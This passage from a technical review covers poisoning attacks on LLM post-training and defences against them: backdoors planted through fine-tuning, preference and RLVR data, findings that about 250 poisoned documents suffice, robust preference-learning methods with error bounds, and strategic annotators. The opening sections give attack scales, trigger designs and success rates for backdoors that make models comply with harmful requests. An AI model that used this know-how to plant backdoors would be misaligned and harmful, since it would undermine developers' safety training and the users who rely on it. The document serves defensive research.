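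Developers usually train a model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before they use preference data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data at both stages for Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured success by how often the final model gave harmful answers to harmful questions containing the trigger.

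The table gives results for the smallest Qwen3 model. The first column is a share of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data, not of all 24,500 examples. The third column is the estimated number of poisoned records, assuming the preference data contained 42,537 comparisons, as in the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, who used the same part of the HH dataset.

| Refusals poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Approximate records | Success |
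|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages together and conclude that splitting a fixed total between the stages works better than using it all in one. The split attack's advantage is even larger when measured in records, since about 450 records did better than 640 in the preference data alone. The attack in the last row used the fewest records of any successful attack in the table, although its percentages add up to 2.5%, which makes it look like a larger attack that achieved less.

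PPO was again more resistant. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning 2% of the refusals as well produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested each stage separately could therefore miss the combined effect.

After poisoned fine-tuning, clean preference training with either DPO or PPO brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Other clean data may protect less well. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) applied DPO with 10,000 clean comparisons of mathematical reasoning to a 3-billion-parameter model that had been trained on poisoned reasoning. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's ordinary performance fell too.

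Learning a poisoned preference does not always change what a model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the HH comparisons to favour responses with a negative attitude towards AI. DPO raised the share of poisoned training pairs on which the model preferred the adversary's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts.

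One possible reason is that DPO trains on the relative probability of two responses, which doesn't directly make the preferred one likely. If a model gives the preferred response a probability of one in a million and the rejected response one in ten thousand, lowering the rejected response to one in a billion reverses the preference, but the model would still almost never write the preferred response.

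### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set makes poisoned samples less effective. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more data for the larger ones. The poisoned samples were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger.

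About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. They did not test preference data, and the closest evidence here is the experiment with user votes. The figure of 250 records also comes from tests of one simple behaviour, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more.

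The local-share argument helps to explain the result. When a trigger never occurs in honest data, every record containing it is poisoned, however much honest data is added. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, honest uses of it increase as the dataset grows, so the poisoned share falls. In the opening example, a dataset ten times as large would contain about 200 honest uses, and the same 500 poisoned records would make up 71% of the comparisons with the phrase instead of 96%.

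Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned a certain name. By themselves, the examples had no effect. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it did not. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

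A simple regression suggests why. Suppose the training task contributes a to the strength of the behaviour and the trigger contributes b. Poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that a + b = 1. If training puts most of the weight on a, the model associates the behaviour with the task rather than the trigger, and the behaviour does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1.

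With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was greatest when 30% were poisoned, and it disappeared when all or none were. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data they added. They tested supervised fine-tuning, so the effect may differ for preference data, where each record already contrasts two responses.

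The fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues included a similar contrast. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They found that the amount of other clean data hardly mattered, but this may not hold without the contrast. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that clean data can also weaken an attack, but this requires the developer to have enough data that they can trust.

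### What this means for measuring risk

A limit on the poisoned share becomes less protective as a dataset grows. A limit of 0.1% allows 10 bad records among 10,000 but 1,000 among a million. If a backdoor needs about 250 bad records, the limit would stop it in the smaller dataset but not in the larger one. Developers therefore need to know both the number and the share of records each source controls.

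Rare cases also need separate checks, but counting the records that contain each phrase would not find every problem. In one test, Fu and colleagues trained models to be unhelpful when a prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, but not 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in the training data, the score was 28 and 32.

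### How closely the tests resemble real training

Most of these experiments used public datasets and models far smaller than the leading ones, and assumed an adversary who controlled several per cent of the data. Many also measured the result immediately after the poisoned stage. A developer would usually continue training, which can suppress a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, but they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of them.

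*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a more realistic amount of data. It poisoned 13,680 comparisons, about 5% of a large open preference dataset, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them for one pass. One annotator would normally supply far fewer comparisons, so an attack on this scale would probably require access to the dataset itself or to many accounts.

Developers also increasingly train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. This training doesn't need preference labels, but it can still be poisoned. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned data was enough to install a backdoor that bypassed a model's safety training.

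## Training on corrupted preferences with a proven error limit

A few training methods have a proof that corrupted comparisons cannot move the result beyond a stated limit. Most of the proofs concern linear reward models, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The methods differ in what the adversary can change and in how fast the error grows with the contamination fraction ε.

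### Trimmed likelihood

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues describe a method they first published in 2024. Their adversary can read the whole dataset and change any share ε of the comparisons, both responses and labels. They call this Huber contamination, but it is the strong contamination model. The responses can be sequences of up to H actions, and a language model that gives one answer per prompt corresponds to H = 1.

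The simplest version of the method has four steps.

1. Split the comparisons at random into three parts. Use one part to make a robust estimate of the covariance of the feature differences between paired responses.
2. Rescale the feature differences in another part with this estimate, then apply a spectral filter to remove records that create excess variance.
3. Fit the reward model to the remaining records by trimmed maximum likelihood.
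4. Give the fitted rewards and the last part of the data to an offline reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted records. An offline method learns from recorded data without trying new actions.

Trimmed maximum likelihood chooses the weights θ together with a subset S that contains a share 1 − ε of the comparisons. It maximises

Σ log σ(θ·vᵢ), summing over i in S

where vᵢ is the feature difference between the winner and loser of comparison i. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates. It keeps the labels that are most probable under the current weights, refits the model to them, and repeats until the total log-likelihood improves by less than ε². Software for least trimmed squares uses the same idea. The alternation may miss the best solution, but Mandal and colleagues prove that its stopping point is close enough for their error limit.

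Without the filter, the alternation works only if the adversary corrupts just the labels. A comparison with a very large feature difference can pull the fit so far towards itself that its false label looks probable, much as a bad input in a regression can have a small residual. The filter removes such comparisons before the alternation starts.

Trimming also distorts clean data. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B and the analyst trims 10% to maximize the likelihood, the ten comparisons dropped are all losses for A. A's fitted win rate is then 60/90, or 67%, even though no label was corrupted.

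### What the data must cover

In the earlier example, only 10 of 1,000 comparisons differed in politeness. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can corrupt all ten, and no method can then recover the weight on politeness. Error limits therefore need an assumption about data coverage, meaning how much the comparisons vary in each direction of the feature space.

Uniform coverage requires the feature differences to vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction. This minimum, ξ after rescaling, must be at least 5ε. The fitted weights then miss the true ones by at most a constant times

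(ε/ξ) × exp(2L + √log(1/(2qε)))

where L is the largest possible length of a response's feature vector and q is the permitted chance of failure. As ε shrinks, the exponential grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so the error is nearly proportional to ε.

Real datasets rarely vary in every direction. A weaker condition requires coverage only where a target policy's responses differ from those in the data. Many sets of weights may then fit the data about equally well, so the method keeps every set whose likelihood is close to the best. It then searches for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across these sets.

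This search needs the slope of the best achievable reward as the weights change. An existing robust method estimates the reward with an error f of order √ε. Estimating the slope from two such values at weights a distance h apart gives an error of about f/h from the reward estimates, plus about h from the spacing. Choosing h = √f minimizes the total, which is then of order √f, or ε^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues reduced this to √ε with a new method that returns the average features of the chosen policy. These averages are the slope, so the method does not divide by a small h.

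| What the data must cover | Error grows like | Factor at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction | nearly ε | 0.14 |
| Directions in which the target policy differs from the data | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the target policy's average features | √ε | 0.10 |

The last column leaves out constants, and its first entry allows a 5% chance of failure. At 1% contamination, the nearly linear rate is no better than √ε. It is smaller than √ε only when ε is below about 0.4%. Including the factor exp(2L) with L = 1 lowers that threshold to about one in 90,000.

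Written in full, the √ε limit also includes a factor of d^(3/2) for d features, but the model's assumptions cap the reward for a single answer at √d. If the other constants are around 1, the limit is informative only when ε is below about 1/d², which is 0.01% for 100 features. The ε^(1/4) method may also have to run the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm a number of times proportional to d⁵/ε³. These results describe how error grows with corruption, but developers can't use them to estimate the damage.

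### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to n agents whose actions affect one another, such as self-driving cars. Each comparison records a separate preference for every agent. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The error is the sum of what each agent could still gain from such a change.

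With uniform coverage, the error is nearly proportional to nε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by one agent at a time, the error is of order n√ε. Neither method is practical, because finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider a looser equilibrium, in which agents coordinate through a shared signal and each decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. The error is again of order n√ε, and the running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

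### Treating wrong labels as sparse outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M for data in which most labels are sound. It gives each comparison its own correction bᵢ, so the probability of the recorded label is

σ(gᵢ + bᵢ)

where gᵢ is the reward gap between the labelled winner and loser. A large positive bᵢ explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. To keep most corrections at zero, R3M adds a penalty of λ|bᵢ| to the loss of each comparison. The best correction for the current rewards has a simple formula:

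bᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − gᵢ, 0)

The correction is positive only if the model gives the label a probability below 1 − λ. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, a comparison has weight σ(−g) in the gradient. Substituting the formula for the correction into the loss changes this weight to the smaller of σ(−g) and λ. R3M therefore caps the weight of each comparison, as Huber's estimator caps the influence of a distant record. A badly wrong label still has a weight of λ, so the method is not redescending.

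A smaller λ reduces the influence of badly wrong labels more, but it also affects more of the other labels. With λ = 0.9, the cap affects only labels with a probability below 10%, and it lowers their weight from at most 1 to 0.9. With λ = 0.1, it lowers the weight of a badly wrong label about tenfold but also affects every label with a probability below 90%. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B. At λ = 0.1, the 40 losses have a total weight of 4, and the 60 wins balance them when 60σ(−g) = 4. The model then predicts that A wins 93% of the time.

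Bukharin and colleagues prove an error limit for a simplified setting in which every prompt–response pair has its own reward. The mean squared error in the reward gaps is at most a constant times

(number of wrong labels + number of prompt–response pairs) / n

for n comparisons. The error vanishes if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, 100 wrong labels among 10,000 could become 1,000 among a million, which lowers their share from 1% to 0.1%. If the wrong share stays at ε, the limit on the squared error never falls below a multiple of ε, so the error itself may remain of order √ε. The proof also assumes that no annotator's bias exceeds a fixed size. Such a bias can make a wrong label likely but not certain, so the theorem does not cover an adversary who always flips.

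The theorem also sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value, any correction would add more penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss, so every bᵢ is zero. The theorem therefore describes the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and does not show that R3M improves on it.

In simulated robot control experiments, R3M did better than ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of task and noise, although the results varied widely between runs. Both methods performed poorly when the researchers flipped the clearest comparisons. With a quarter of each batch flipped this way, R3M achieved 16–26% of the performance of training on the true reward, compared with 8–21% for ordinary training.

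They also added R3M to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on unaltered human comparisons. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. The win rate was 64.1% with R3M and 59.9% with ordinary DPO in dialogue, and 62.1% and 57.7% in summarisation. With 800 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these gains are suggestive but not conclusive. A simpler method, which discarded low-confidence labels and trained again, scored 62.6% in summarisation but only 55.1% in dialogue. R3M also beat DPO after the researchers flipped some labels at random.

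R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels as possible outliers. Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in the same dialogue dataset were corrupted. R3M's figure depends directly on λ, so neither number reliably measures how many labels are wrong.

### Removing the comparisons whose flips matter most

Yang and colleagues score each comparison by the length of βv, the fixed gradient shift that a label flip causes in log-linear DPO. Their method, Trim-K, sets K to an upper limit on the number of flips and removes the K comparisons with the highest scores before training, whether or not their labels are false.

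The error in the gradient has two sources. Some comes from discarding clean data, and the rest comes from flipped comparisons that survive the trimming:

error = (clean gradient after trimming − full clean gradient) + (1/(N − K)) Σ βvᵢ

The sum covers the flipped comparisons that remain. Let c be the highest score left after trimming and S the sum of the K scores removed. At most K flips survive, so their contribution is at most Kc/(N − K). The removed gradients contribute at most S/N to the trimming bias, and giving the others slightly more weight adds at most Kc/N. The total error is therefore at most

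(S + Kc)/N + Kc/(N − K)

Dividing this by the curvature of the loss limits the change in the model's weights.

For plain DPO, K flips can change the gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than the limit for Trim-K. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and the adversary can flip 100. The limit is then 0.020 for plain DPO and 0.030 for Trim-K. Trimming lowers the possible damage from the attack to 0.005, but the limit on the bias it introduces is 0.025. Trim-K helps only if the removed comparisons are similar enough to the others that the actual bias is much smaller than this limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods.

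Soft-Trim-K keeps all the data but gives less weight to the K highest-scoring comparisons. The comparison with the r-th highest score has weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K, and 1 otherwise. The results are close to those of Trim-K when τ is small and to those of plain DPO when τ is large.

### Tests with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, of which they flipped 48,000. They trained a linear layer on 384 features from a small, frozen text model, then measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a DPO model trained on clean data. A divergence of zero means that the defence fully restored the clean result. The regularised versions of the methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

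The high-impact attack flipped the comparisons with the highest scores. The targeted attack flipped comparisons that together pushed the model towards the opposite of what it would have learned from clean data. The table also includes Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), which other researchers designed for shifts in the population that supplies the preferences.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
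|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
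| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K got its best result when the adversary used the same ranking as the defence, so trimming removed every flipped comparison. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and Trim-K has the same divergence on clean data.

Against the targeted attack, Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, so 25% of the remaining data was still corrupted. Regularisation provided most of the protection, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296. Adding Trim-K reduced it further to 0.1176. Trim-K's ranking contributed to this gain, because removing the same number of comparisons at random gave a divergence about 0.009 higher.

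Robust DPO, which assumes random flips, performed best against them and worst against targeted flips. Dr. DPO also failed badly against the targeted attack. It gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability, and a model that has started to learn from coordinated false labels can assign low probability to the uncorrupted ones. WDPO had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, but its result was almost as far from the clean model when no labels were flipped.

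### Misjudging the corruption budget

The Trim-K guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, a number the developer usually does not know. Setting K too high discards or down-weights clean comparisons. With no flips and K set to 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack at 20% of 6,000 comparisons and varied the share that the defender assumed. They measured the divergence over two responses per prompt instead of 100, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. On the Reddit data, assuming a larger share steadily worsened Trim-K but slightly improved its regularised version:

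| Assumed share | Trim-K | Trim-K, regularised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| 8% | 0.081 | 0.038 |
| 16% | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 32% | 0.089 | 0.036 |

The researchers also chose the K that kept the model closest to the clean one on held-out prompts. Across three datasets and four defences, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at or above the true corruption rate of 20%. The best-performing K may therefore be too low for the guarantee to apply, and it is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. A developer without a clean model could not choose K this way.

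A defence can also do more harm than a small attack. With 5% targeted flips, plain DPO had a divergence of 0.010 to 0.015 across the three datasets, while the regularised methods had 0.023 to 0.039. With 20% and 30% flips, regularised Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K did better than plain DPO on all three datasets. Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, so the results at 5% may be more relevant to a developer who expects little corruption.

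### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What may be corrupted | Main assumptions | Growth of the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and trimmed likelihood | responses and labels | linear rewards, known ε, good coverage | nearly ε, √ε or ε^(1/4) |
| R3M | labels, with limited bias | a separate reward for each prompt–response pair | √ε for a constant corrupted share |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | labels | log-linear policy, known limit K, weights that stay in a bounded region | K/N, divided by the curvature |

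Trim-K has the simplest dependence on the corrupted share, but it protects only against label flips. An adversary who can also write responses could give false comparisons small feature differences so that they survive the trimming. The filter used with trimmed likelihood can handle altered features but needs more coverage.

### Large neural networks

None of these proofs covers a large neural network with every layer trained. The features of such a network change during training, and its loss has no single minimum that an alternating method is guaranteed to approach. Nika and colleagues know of no likelihood method with a corruption guarantee beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. A developer could still run trimmed likelihood on a neural reward model, but each round would need more training. The proof allows a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε²,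 which is 10,000 at 1% contamination, although far fewer may be enough in practice.

The linear theory does apply if the developer freezes the network and trains only its final layer, but uniform coverage is then hard to achieve. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, the squared length of a feature difference is at most 4, so the variance is at most 4/d in at least one of d directions. Since coverage must be at least 5ε, the theorem requires ε to be at most 0.8/d. For 4,096 features and 160,800 comparisons, as in the dataset Kusaka and colleagues used, this limit allows about 31 corrupted comparisons.

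Weaker coverage conditions would allow more corruption, but they leave some directions unprotected. Rare trigger phrases are a likely example.

Yang and colleagues also tested a small nonlinear model, a network of 272 weights on top of frozen features. With 30% targeted flips, the average divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.115 for regularised Trim-K. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for regularised Trim-K to 0.106, because the effect of a flip changes as a nonlinear model trains. Trim-K without regularisation again did worse than plain DPO.

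Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work. R3M is the only method in the comparison table whose designers tested it on a full language model, and in that test they flipped preference labels at random.

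## Annotators who control many records or report strategically

An error limit stated as a share of records can mislead when some annotators supply far more records than others. Annotators may also misstate their preferences to make the model suit them, rather than to cause damage. Defences against both problems track who supplied each comparison, but they can wrongly flag people with sincere, unusual preferences as attackers.

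### Contamination by person and by record

Suppose 100 annotators supply 10,000 comparisons of responses A and B. One of them supplies 2,000, and the other 99 supply about 81 each. If the prolific annotator is malicious, 1% of the annotators but 20% of the records are corrupted, so a guarantee that covers up to 5% corrupted records does not apply. If the honest annotators choose A 60% of the time and the malicious one always chooses B, A's overall share is 0.8 × 60% = 48%, so B wins.

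Weighting annotators equally prevents this. The analyst calculates each annotator's share of choices for A and averages the 100 shares, which gives 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%. This loses some precision, because one person's 2,000 records count no more than another's 81. If all the annotators were honest and had the same preferences, the weighted estimate from 10,000 comparisons would be about as precise as an unweighted one from 8,160.

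The same weighting increases the influence of malicious annotators who supply few records each. If 20 of the 100 annotators are malicious and supply five comparisons each, they control 1% of the records but 20% of the weight.

Ordinary RLHF pools the comparisons, giving equal weight to each record rather than each annotator. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for rewards that are linear in fixed features, with the same mix of prompts in training and use. Under these conditions, the trained model affects people's welfare, on average, as if it settled each choice by picking an annotator at random, in proportion to how many labels they supplied, and copying that person's answer. The prolific annotator in the example would settle one choice in five.

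Knowing who supplied each record can also make an estimate more accurate. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced a model in which each person sends a batch of records and a share ε of the people are malicious. With one record per person, 10% malicious annotators can lower A's share from 60% to 54%. With 80 records per person, the honest annotators' individual shares have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points around 60%, and the malicious 10% can move the median of the individual shares by only about 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.8 points. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) gave polynomial-time algorithms with close to the smallest possible error.

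This gain depends on honest people having similar preferences. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested a related problem, in which several auditors estimate how differently a model treats two groups. For every ten honest auditors, three adversaries sent false reports. As the honest auditors' data became more varied, the error rose to as much as 0.25 for the median and 0.21 for the trimmed mean. A method designed for varied data kept the error below 0.05.

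### Caps on influence and fake accounts

When each person rates only a few items, some items may have no honest ratings. A single malicious voter can then set such an item's median score, even though the median has a breakdown point of 1/2. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) cap each voter's effect on any item's score at a chosen amount L.

Their capped median is the value z that minimises

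z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter n's score for the item. Unless z coincides with one of the scores, it equals L times the number of scores above it minus the number below. One voter can therefore move the result by at most L, and F voters by at most F × L. With L = 0.1, a lone score of 100 gives a result of 0.1. But three honest scores of 1 give only 0.3, and it takes ten to reach 1.

Voters also use rating scales differently, so Allouah and colleagues built a fuller method called Mehestan. It stretches each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, adjusts them by comparing voters who rated the same items, and combines the results with the capped median. If voters agree about everything except the scale, and any two of them have enough rated items in common, the method recovers their shared preferences once each item has more than

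(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

ratings. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L = 0.1, this is 1,280 ratings per item. Halving the cap doubles the number.

In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, a cap of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers and improved it when there were attackers. The simulated attackers all submitted the same random scores, so a better-planned attack might do more damage.

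Weighting by person and capping influence both treat each account as a separate person. An attacker who opens 100 accounts alongside 100 honest annotators gets half the total weight under the first method, and can move the score by 100 × L under the second. Fake accounts can be very cheap. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for a marketplace of AI agents, notes that when sellers are ranked by number of buyers, a seller can reach the top by making tiny payments to itself from fake buyers.

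*ADAGE* (2025) describes two general remedies: having a trusted third party tie each account to one person, or placing a burden on every account, such as a computational puzzle. Identity checks do not stop real people from coordinating. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies such coordination in Community Notes, a system in which users rate fact-checking notes on social media posts. Accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together become easier to detect. Some defences that make attacks harder may also delay helpful notes.

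### Why the median gives no reason to lie

A strategic annotator wants a particular result and lies only if that moves the outcome closer to it. Suppose five annotators decide how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideal levels are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The mean is 5.2. If the annotator who wants 6 reports 10, the mean rises to exactly 6. The others have similar reasons to exaggerate. If they all keep adjusting, their reports settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, which reveal little about what most of them want.

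The median of the honest reports is 5. The annotator who wants 6 cannot raise the median by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below 5 would lower it. The same holds in reverse for annotators who want less than 5, and the one who wants 5 already has it.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by lying, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes results less as they move away from it in either direction.

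In 1980, Hervé Moulin identified all the strategyproof rules that use only the reported ideals, treat everyone alike and never choose a result that could be improved for someone without making it worse for anyone else. They are exactly the rules that take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed values chosen in advance. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) call these fixed values phantom votes in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. With five annotators there are four phantoms. Placing two at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, and placing all four at 0 gives the lowest report.

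Spacing the phantoms evenly, at 2, 4, 6 and 8, gives the uniform median. If three annotators report 0 and two report 10, the ordinary median is 0, but the uniform median is 4, the same as the mean. Jennings and colleagues prove that the uniform median is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way.

### What is lost in several dimensions

Annotators usually care about several qualities at once, such as caution, length and tone. Taking the median of each quality separately is still strategyproof if everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal, but a group may gain by lying together. The result can also be one nobody would choose. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reports, gives each project a third of the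 budget.

The geometric median is not strategyproof. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a report directly away from the geometric median leaves the median unchanged, so simple exaggeration does not work. A successful lie has to change the report's direction from the median.

In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) measured how much a voter can gain by lying. They divided the distance from the voter's ideal to the result of honest voting by the distance from that ideal to the result of the voter's best lie. This ratio is about 1.15 in a simple example with three voters, but they proved that it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the dataset.

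The extreme cases require the other reports to fall almost on a line and the liar's ideal point to be in a specific place. With many voters drawn from a smooth distribution, the gain from lying has a limit that depends on how unevenly opinions are spread. If Λ is the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the average distance at the geometric median, this limit is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ), which is 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100. The best lie usually moves a report towards the most polarised direction. If many voters do this, the reports become even more polarised, which further increases the gain from lying.

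Rescaling the dimensions before taking the geometric median can reduce what an annotator gains by misreporting, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to find the right scaling. Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that, in two dimensions, the only continuous strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike take a separate median along each axis, with or without phantom votes.

### Strategic annotators in RLHF

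*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators with different linear rewards. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across the annotators. An annotator lies by labelling comparisons as if they had other preferences.

For example, suppose response A has feature values of 1/2 and 1/2, and response B has 3/4 and 0. One annotator values only the first feature, and another values only the second. A has a total reward of 1 and B has 3/4, so the developer chooses A, which gives the first annotator a reward of 1/2. If that annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's reported total falls to 1/2. The developer then chooses B, which gives the first annotator 3/4. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

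One annotator can also do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a worst case in which one annotator gains slightly from B and everyone else likes A. B is strong in a feature that nobody values, but the annotator pretends to value it intensely. A standard method then chooses B, and total reward falls from near its maximum to almost zero.

This example allows the liar to report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A liar can do something similar under the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently an annotator chooses one response over another. If a developer averages the annotators' fitted score gaps, one liar who chooses a response 99% of the time can offset 11 honest annotators who choose the other response 60% of the time.

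Pooling the labels limits this effect but does not remove it. An annotator who supplies 20% of the labels and honestly prefers A 60% of the time can raise A's overall share by 8 percentage points by always choosing A. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the incentive to exaggerate disappears if honest annotators always choose the response they prefer, because their labels then leave no room for exaggeration.

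Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, which gives annotators no reason to lie, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a vote has at least three possible winners and voters may have any preferences, the theorem implies that the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter always decides. Suppose the dictator values one response at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other 99 annotators value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The dictatorship chooses the first response, with a total reward of 1 instead of 99.99.

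The theorem does not apply to a choice between only two responses, so Wojtowicz and colleagues let annotators vote on each such choice separately. These votes are strategyproof but do not measure how strongly people care. If a few people care strongly and most care slightly in the opposite direction, following a randomly chosen annotator can therefore achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. This pattern was uncommon in the four real datasets they examined, and the welfare loss in those datasets was limited.

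Kleine Buening and colleagues instead accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), has four steps.

1. Fit a separate reward model to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that is plausible for each annotator given the limited data.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median of each weight across annotators.
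4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

The algorithm assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, so exaggeration achieves nothing. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, estimation error leaves a possible gain from lying of order √(d/n), provided each annotator's comparisons cover the features well. The loss in average reward is of order

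√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

With 10 features and 100 annotators, the first term is 0.32. If we ignore constants, the second term falls to the same size only when each annotator supplies a million comparisons.

The first term also appears to rest on the proof's claim that the median approaches the mean as the number of annotators grows, but this claim is false for skewed preferences. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the mean is +1, but in a large group the median is −1. The algorithm would then suppress a feature with a positive average value because the people who care most about it are a minority.

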